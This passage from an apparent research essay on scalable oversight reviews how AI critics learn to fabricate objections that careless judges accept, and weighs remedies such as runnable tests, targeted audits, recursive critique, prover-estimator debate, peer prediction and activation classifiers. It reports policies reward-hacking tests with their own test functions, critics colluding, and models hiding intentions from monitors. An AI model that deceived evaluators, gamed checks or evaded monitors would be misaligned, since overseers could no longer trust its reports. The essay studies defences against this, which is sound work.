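The judges in these experiments could check much of what they were shown. The normal DeepMind judge could solve most of the problems alone, and the stronger judge in the Qwen debate experiment gave almost perfect verdicts at the start. Even the weakened DeepMind judge had the full solution and could, in principle, have searched it for a quotation the critic had invented. The critic's bluffs worked because the judge was careless in checking claims it could have verified.

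The experiments are good evidence that critics learn to fabricate when checking is weak. Nobody has yet tested what happens when checking is impossible, but it would be surprising if critics became more honest, since fabricating would be even less risky.

The policy's improvement is much less likely to carry over because it depended on a positive acceptance gap. That gap disappears when the critic objects to every answer and the judge has zero separation, and averaging, subtraction and longer training cannot create one.

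Word limits may not carry over either. A hundred words were enough to explain why a cubic equation had only one real solution. They would be enough to state the problem with Lemma 7, but not to guide an evaluator through the twenty pages of estimates needed to confirm it. Kenton and colleagues concede that their word limits prevent the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. They also expect plausible but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in subjective fields than in mathematics. Elasky and colleagues describe debate as a tool for tasks with verifiable answers and say its use elsewhere needs separate testing.

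None of the three experiments measured separation directly. The researchers compared verdicts on answers with the truth and read samples of the debates, but they did not label every objection as true or false. Their figures therefore can't show what share of the critics' objections were invented, or how much more often the judges upheld real objections than invented ones.

The known answers also revealed problems that would otherwise have been hard to see. In the Qwen debate experiment, the researchers could compare the judge's verdicts with the answer key, so they knew it was rejecting correct solutions. Without the key, they would have seen only a critic that won more and more debates, as it would have if it had become better at finding real flaws.

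## Ways to make true and invented objections distinguishable

An evaluator who cannot tell true objections from invented ones needs new information that accompanies true objections more often than invented ones. A rebuttal can help if the evaluator can follow it, and committing to an answer first can help if the evaluator can solve the problem. For claims the evaluator cannot assess, developers need either another way to check them or a way to proceed without checking.

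### Objections that a computer can test

The most direct solution is to accept only objections that a computer can check. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains critics this way. The critic reads the policy's answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a date in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An outside tool, the validator, then checks the objection. If the critic is right, it earns 1 and the policy earns 0. Otherwise, the policy earns 1 and the critic earns 0.

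A correct answer has to pass every possible check, so a critic that can find the check an answer is most likely to fail makes the others unnecessary. On eight-sentence biographies, training with such a critic raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and used 5.7 times as many checks. Training on a reward model's scores, with no checking, reached only 72.3%.

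Late in training, about 60% of the facts the critic challenged were correct, but the validator rejected these false objections, so they earned the critic no reward. In a test with a smaller model, the team replaced the validator's results with random labels. Without a reliable check, the contest between the two models did not improve accuracy, and the share of correct facts fell slightly, from 61.9% to 60.7%.

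The experiment also supports Kenton and colleagues' view that the critic should keep learning, at least where a validator prevents it from being rewarded for invented objections. With a fixed critic, the policy learned to avoid challenges by stating fewer facts. Correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8, whereas they rose to 21.6 with a trained critic. On programming problems, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34% in three rounds, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

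A test can settle an objection only if somebody knows the right result. In the earlier example of the star-shaped network, running the program would have confirmed that it returned 6, but not whether the right answer was 4, as the critic claimed, or 5. A critic that can choose both the input and the expected output can make a correct program appear to fail, so the expected output has to come from a trusted source, such as a slow but simple program that tries every case.

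Many objections to proofs need a lot of preparation before a computer can check them. In principle, an evaluator could require the critic who raised the Lemma 19 objection to supply a sequence of points in the set whose limit lies outside it. No such sequence exists, so the invented objection would fail. But a computer could check a proposed sequence only if someone had translated the definitions in section 4 into a language such as Lean, and a person would still have to confirm that the translation matched the original.

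### Expensive checks on a sample of cases

Where a computer can't check objections, a specialist may still be able to check a few. The earlier calculation assumed that she would choose them at random. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether targeted checks work better than random ones, and what reward to give an answer that fails a check.

One experiment trained policies to write programs and used no critic. A quick check ran some tests, but a policy could cheat it by supplying its own test function. A stronger check ran the real tests, but only on a sample of the programs that had passed the quick check. Each policy wrote 16 programs per problem, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the 16.

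Giving a caught cheat the same reward as an honest failure can remove the training signal. Suppose a group of four programs contains two cheats, which each receive 3.5, and two honest failures, which each receive 0.5. The average is 2, so training favours the cheats by 1.5. If the stronger check catches both cheats and reduces their rewards to 0.5, all four programs score the same, and the policy learns nothing from them. Li and colleagues instead set a caught cheat's reward to twice the failure reward minus the pass reward, which is −2.5 in this example. The average becomes −1 and the cheats fall 1.5 below it, so training now discourages them as strongly as it had encouraged them.

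The team checked whole groups of programs, starting with those that had the fewest passes, because a cheat gains most when few others in its group pass. Its score is then furthest above the group's average. Under the team's scoring, a program that passes alone in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.75. If eight pass, each has an advantage of 0.97, and if 15 pass, each has an advantage of 0.25.

All runs on the main set of problems started from a model that cheated in about a quarter of its programs. The team checked a third of the passes. In all three runs with targeted checks, cheating almost disappeared within about ten training steps. With the same penalty but groups checked in random order, cheating rose to between 36% and 52%, almost as high as with no checks. Targeting also needed about half as many checks in total, because a policy that cheats less produces fewer passes to check. When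 caught cheats received only the reward for failure, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left cheating at 46%. With the penalty of −2.5, the same checks reduced it to 0.04%.

Targeted checks worked when they covered 20% of passes but failed at 10%. A larger penalty made up for the rarer checks only briefly, although in the economic calculation it can compensate for them. With 10% coverage and a penalty of −11.5, cheating fell to about 2%, then rose to 10% by the end of the run and to 45% when training continued. Two other ways of strengthening the correction worked at 10% coverage, though the team tried each only once.

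To apply this to a critic, a developer could use the evaluator's verdict as the quick check and the specialist's as the strong one. The critic would write several objections to each answer, and the specialist would start with the answers that had the fewest objections upheld by the evaluator. This could take a lot of specialist time. One of the team's 40-step runs was allowed about 1,500 strong checks. If each took an afternoon, one specialist would need about six years of working days.

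Li and colleagues also assumed that the strong check makes no errors that the policy can exploit, and they warn that training would push a policy towards any blind spots in the check. Similarly, a critic checked by specialists could learn to recognise objections that no specialist can settle, and then invent those without risk.

### Critiques of critiques

Another model can do some of the checking if judging a critique is easier than judging the answer. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested whether this remains true at each further level of critique in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025). In their procedure, a first-level critic compares two answers to a question and gives its own answer. A second-level critic reads the two answers and two first-level critiques, and a third-level critic also reads two second-level critiques.

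The first experiments used 32 people at every level. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, people who answered directly were right 66% of the time, first-level critics 83%, second-level critics 91% and third-level critics 94%. Part of this improvement came from the extra effort. A third-level critique takes about as much total effort as seven independent answers, and a majority vote among seven answers was right 86% of the time. The best alternative use of the same effort, a vote among second-level critiques, was right 91% of the time, less than three points below the third-level critics.

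People then judged answers and critiques written by AI models on harder questions. In mathematics, people answering alone were right 44% of the time. With critiques from a 72-billion-parameter model, they were right 69% of the time at the first level, 70% at the second and 66% at the third. If each figure is based on 64 questions, as in the first experiments, its standard error is about six points, so the differences between levels are too small to establish whether the later levels helped or hurt. People did much better when they saw the model's work, but the model alone was right 63% of the time, so much of that gain could have come from accepting its answers.

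When AI models filled every level, they mostly repeated whatever the previous level had agreed on. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B on questions it found difficult:

| The two inputs the critic compared | First-level critic right | Third-level critic right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| One right and one wrong | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.1% | 1.3% |

The critic did little better than chance when one input was right and the other wrong, and two more levels did not help. When both inputs were wrong, a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, corrected them 13.6% of the time at the first level and 2.7% at the third.

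A simple calculation explains why a chain of critiques has to end in something the evaluator can check. Suppose each new claim in the chain is a reply to the one before it. Let c measure how closely the truth of a new claim tracks the truth of the previous one. It is 1 if settling the new claim always settles the old one, and 0 if it never helps. Let s be the evaluator's separation on the last claim, the only one she judges. If each claim's truth depends only on that of the one before, then after n replies

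separation on the original objection = cⁿ × s

If c = 0.9 and s = 0.6, three replies give the evaluator a separation of 0.44 on an objection that she could not have judged directly. With ten replies, the separation falls to 0.21. If s is 0, the separation is 0 regardless of the number of replies.

In the Lemma 19 dispute, a second critic might reply that Definition 4.2 adds the boundary to the set. A third might object that the definition uses a different notion of distance from the one on page 52. This chain of objections helps the evaluator if both pages state their notion of distance in a sentence, because she can then compare them, but not if deciding whether the two notions agree takes another twenty pages of argument. The experts' ratings also gave DeepSeek's second check on its critic a reliable end point.

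### Doubting an argument without naming the flaw

A critic may know that one of the obfuscated arguments described earlier contains an error, but can only guess where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that let the critic express its doubt as probabilities.

Prime numbers illustrate the problem. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, and finding them may take too long to be practical. Suppose a dishonest debater, Alice, claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of the 100 claims is false, but not which one. If he has to identify a false claim, he will usually pick a true one and lose.

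Under the new rules, Bob gives a probability that each claim is true. Alice then chooses one claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She breaks that claim into smaller ones, Bob gives probabilities for those, and they continue until a claim is small enough for a person to judge. Alice earns reward at each stage only if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error.

If exactly one interval contains a factor, Bob can give each claim a probability of 99% while remaining certain that one of them is false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so any claim she picks will be true about 99 times in 100, as Bob predicted, and on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that prevents her from gaining much from false claims and takes only moderately more computation than hers.

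If the policy plays Alice and the critic plays Bob, the critic no longer has to name a flaw, which would remove one incentive to invent flaws. The critic could still lie by giving low probabilities to true claims. An honest policy could then challenge those probabilities until a person judged one of them, if the policy's argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small errors in its parts have little effect on its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps is much less stable. If exactly one randomly chosen step is wrong, each step has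 a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ = 100.

The protocol tends to reject true arguments that are unstable, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. It therefore works better for conclusions supported by many partly independent pieces of evidence than for the 60-page proof. For mathematical claims, the team suggests requiring proofs in Lean instead.

The guarantees also assume that an honest policy can answer every smaller claim correctly and that a person judges the last one correctly. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects this. The evidence so far is purely theoretical, as the team has not yet trained language models with these rules.

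### Paying critics for predicting each other

If no reliable check exists, a developer can compare critics with each other. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays people for reports that help predict what others will report. The method assumes that when two people honestly examine the same thing, their reports will be related, and a third person can use that relationship to judge the reports.

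Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely the second model was to give its answer, first without seeing the first model's answer and then after seeing it. The first model's payment is

log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer)

The payment is positive if the first answer made the second less surprising. The expert doesn't have to know which answer is right.

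Suppose two critics read the same proofs, of which 20% contain a deep flaw. As with the earlier selective critic, each objects to 80% of flawed proofs and 5% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. Each critic then objects to 20% of proofs. When the first objects, the probability that the second does too rises from 20% to 65%. When the first stays silent, it falls to about 9%. With natural logarithms, the first critic's payments are:

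| | Second critic objects | Second critic stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| First critic objects | 1.18 | −0.83 |
| First critic stays silent | −0.83 | 0.13 |

These rewards favour honesty. A critic that believes it has found a flaw can expect 0.48 for reporting it and −0.49 for staying silent. A critic that has found nothing can expect 0.05 for staying silent and −0.65 for inventing a flaw. Objecting to every proof earns a high reward when the evaluator can't check, but here two critics that always object both earn zero, because the expert can predict their reports in advance and so learns nothing from them.

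Suppose both critics have learned to mistakenly conclude, whenever a proof uses a theorem about closed sets, that the set is missing part of its boundary. Both raise the Lemma 19 objection, and each receives a reward of 1.18, the same as if the flaw were real. If this happens on 10% of proofs and the expert adjusts its estimates to match, the reward falls only to 1.02. Under the original rewards, a critic that judges the set correctly and raises no objection receives −0.83 because the other critic still objects, so the method would train it to repeat the mistake.

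Peer prediction therefore rewards a critic for reporting what it believes, even when that belief is false. Critics can also score well by agreeing on a rule that has nothing to do with their beliefs. Suppose two critics object whenever a proof has an odd number of pages, which is true of half the proofs. An expert who knows that they always agree, but not why, would raise the probability it gives the second critic's actual report from 50% to 100% after seeing the first critic's. Each critic would score 0.69 on every proof, compared with an average of 0.13 for honest reports. Qiu and colleagues prove that one participant can't gain by deceiving alone, but their theorems don't cover such collusion.

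Their experiments gave encouraging results where honest models were common. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than training on direct ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

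In another test, the team varied how many of four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive participants scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest participants still scored higher at that point, and results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The team suggests that a weak expert relies more on the first answer because it can't work out the second alone, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and lowers the deceptive participant's score further.

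Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' background beliefs differ more outside the sciences. Unfortunately, the method seems to work best in fields where other kinds of checking are also easiest. The experiments also tested the method on answers to questions, not on objections. Critics built from the same model would be especially likely to share mistakes, so a developer who tries peer prediction should use critics with different origins and training.

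### Honesty learned on checkable claims

A developer could instead train the critic only on claims that someone can check, and rely on it to stay honest about the rest. Unverifiable objections would earn no reward, so the critic would have no direct incentive to invent them. The evaluator still could not tell a true objection of this kind from a false one by reading it, so she would have to trust the critic's habits, as she would trust its track record.

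As with the evaluation simulator described earlier, a critic's good training record can't show whether it reports flaws it believes are real or only flaws that would pass a check. The habit it learns depends on which one comes up first in training or is simpler to learn, and on whether the critic can recognise a claim that nobody will check. A 60-page proof in a specialised field would be an obvious sign that nobody will check.

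Audits provide some indirect evidence that good behaviour can carry over from checkable claims to uncheckable ones. After Li and colleagues checked a third of the passing programs in training, their policies cheated on only 0.1% to 0.3% of answers to new problems. Policies trained with checks in random order cheated on 49% to 62%. The successful policies had not simply memorised which training problems were risky. But the new problems were of the same kind as the training problems, and the strong check could have settled every answer. The experiment therefore tested a much smaller step than moving to uncheckable claims.

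A developer can test whether a critic stays honest on objections that are harder to check than those it trained on by keeping the harder labels out of training. For example, the critic could train on objections that a specialist can settle within ten minutes. The developer would then measure how often its objections are false when a specialist needs an hour to settle them, and when she needs a day. If the rate rises from 5% to 7% and then 10%, the increase may only reflect the difficulty of the work. A jump from 5% to 40% just beyond the training range would suggest that the critic had learned which objections were too hard to be checked in training. If the developer later trains on the harder labels, they can no longer serve as evidence, because training would have rewarded honesty on those objections too.

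A good result might not carry over to claims that nobody can settle, because a specialist eventually settled even the hardest objections in the test, and a critic could treat the two kinds differently. The method is more convincing if the critic can't tell whether a claim can be settled, but then the critic may also be unsure whether its own objections are true.

### Evidence from inside the critic

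A critic that knowingly invents a flaw has information the evaluator lacks, and the critic's activations (the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text) may contain a trace of it. A developer could record activations while the critic writes objections already known to be sincere or invented, then train a simple classifier to tell them apart. When the critic raises an objection that nobody can check, the classifier could then estimate whether the critic believes it.

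A classifier that reads the critic's activations would give the evaluator new information. Two objections with equally convincing text could come with different activations, so the proof that no reward can separate them would no longer apply. But the classifier can detect only a difference between what the critic writes and what it believes, so it can't distinguish sincere mistakes from true objections. Suppose, for illustration, that it flags 70% of deliberate inventions and 5% of sincere objections, and the evaluator rejects whatever it flags. If every false objection is a deliberate invention, the evaluator's separation (her rejection rate for false objections minus her rejection rate for true ones) is 0.65. If half are sincere mistakes, it falls to about 0.33, and if all are, it is zero.

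The share of sincere mistakes may grow during training. A reward for upheld objections reinforces any objection that evaluators uphold, whether or not it is true. This could train the critic to readily report boundary problems that aren't there without holding any separate information that they are absent, and the classifier would then have nothing to detect.

The classifier learns from verified objections but also has to work on unverifiable ones, so the same problem of carry-over applies. Using its output as a reward could also train the critic to invent objections that escape detection. Li and colleagues mention earlier work in which training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning taught it to hide its intentions. Training against a monitor of activations might create similar pressure to evade it. A developer can reduce that pressure by using the classifier only to choose which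 objections a specialist should examine, and not as a reward.

### Waiting for outcomes

Later events will settle some claims that nobody can check today. A program may crash in use, another mathematician may find a counterexample, or a predicted event may fail to happen. A developer can record each objection with the evaluator's verdict and later reward the critic according to what happened. Unlike peer prediction or a classifier, this method can provide information about whether an objection is true.

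The absence of a visible failure is only weak evidence that an objection was invented. Suppose half of all objections to a set of programs are genuine, and 40% of genuine flaws cause a visible failure within a year, while invented flaws never do. An objection with no visible failure after a year still has a 37.5% chance of being genuine. Treating all such objections as false would punish the critic for 60% of the genuine flaws it finds. The developer could instead give a reward of 1 for a confirmed flaw and 0 otherwise, so that a genuine objection would earn 0.4 on average and an invented one nothing. This would favour genuine objections, but with no penalty for invented ones, the critic could still increase its expected reward by objecting to everything.

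Acting on an objection can also prevent anyone from checking it. If the developer believes the critic and discards the program, nobody will learn whether it would have crashed. To avoid this, the developer would have to run some of the disputed programs anyway, in a test environment where failure does no harm. That is reasonable for software but not for medical advice.

Delayed outcomes are also a problem for training, because a critic may be updated thousands of times before the first one arrives, and the reward would then apply to a version that no longer exists. An error in a proof that few people read could go unnoticed for years. Late outcomes are more useful for testing evaluators and for deciding how far to trust a critic that is no longer being updated.

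Developers can shorten the wait by using old cases. They could give the critic a proof that experts accepted for years before someone found the error, along with similar proofs that have survived close scrutiny, and ask it to comment on each. The critic's training data must not include the later discovery, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. Errors that people eventually noticed may also be easier to find than those still undiscovered.

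### What each remedy adds and requires

| Remedy | Information added | Condition required |
|---|---|---|
| Objections as runnable tests | Whether the answer fails a particular check | The flaw can be tested, and a trusted source knows the right result |
| Expensive checks on a sample | A specialist's verdict on some objections | Specialists can settle the sampled claims reliably, and check enough of them |
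| Critiques of critiques | A smaller claim that bears on the original | The evaluator can judge the last claim, and each reply stays relevant |
| Prover-estimator debate | Whether the policy can find errors in the critic's probabilities | The argument is stable, the policy can answer the smaller claims, and a person can judge the last one |
| Peer prediction | How well one critic's report predicts another's | Critics don't collude or share the same mistakes |
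| Honesty training on checkable claims | A reason to trust the critic's habits | Those habits carry over to claims that nobody will check |
| The critic's internal activations | An estimate of whether the critic believes its objection | The critic knows when it is inventing, and the signal survives training and carries over |
| Delayed outcomes | What eventually happened | The flaw has visible effects soon enough, and acting on the objection doesn't hide them |
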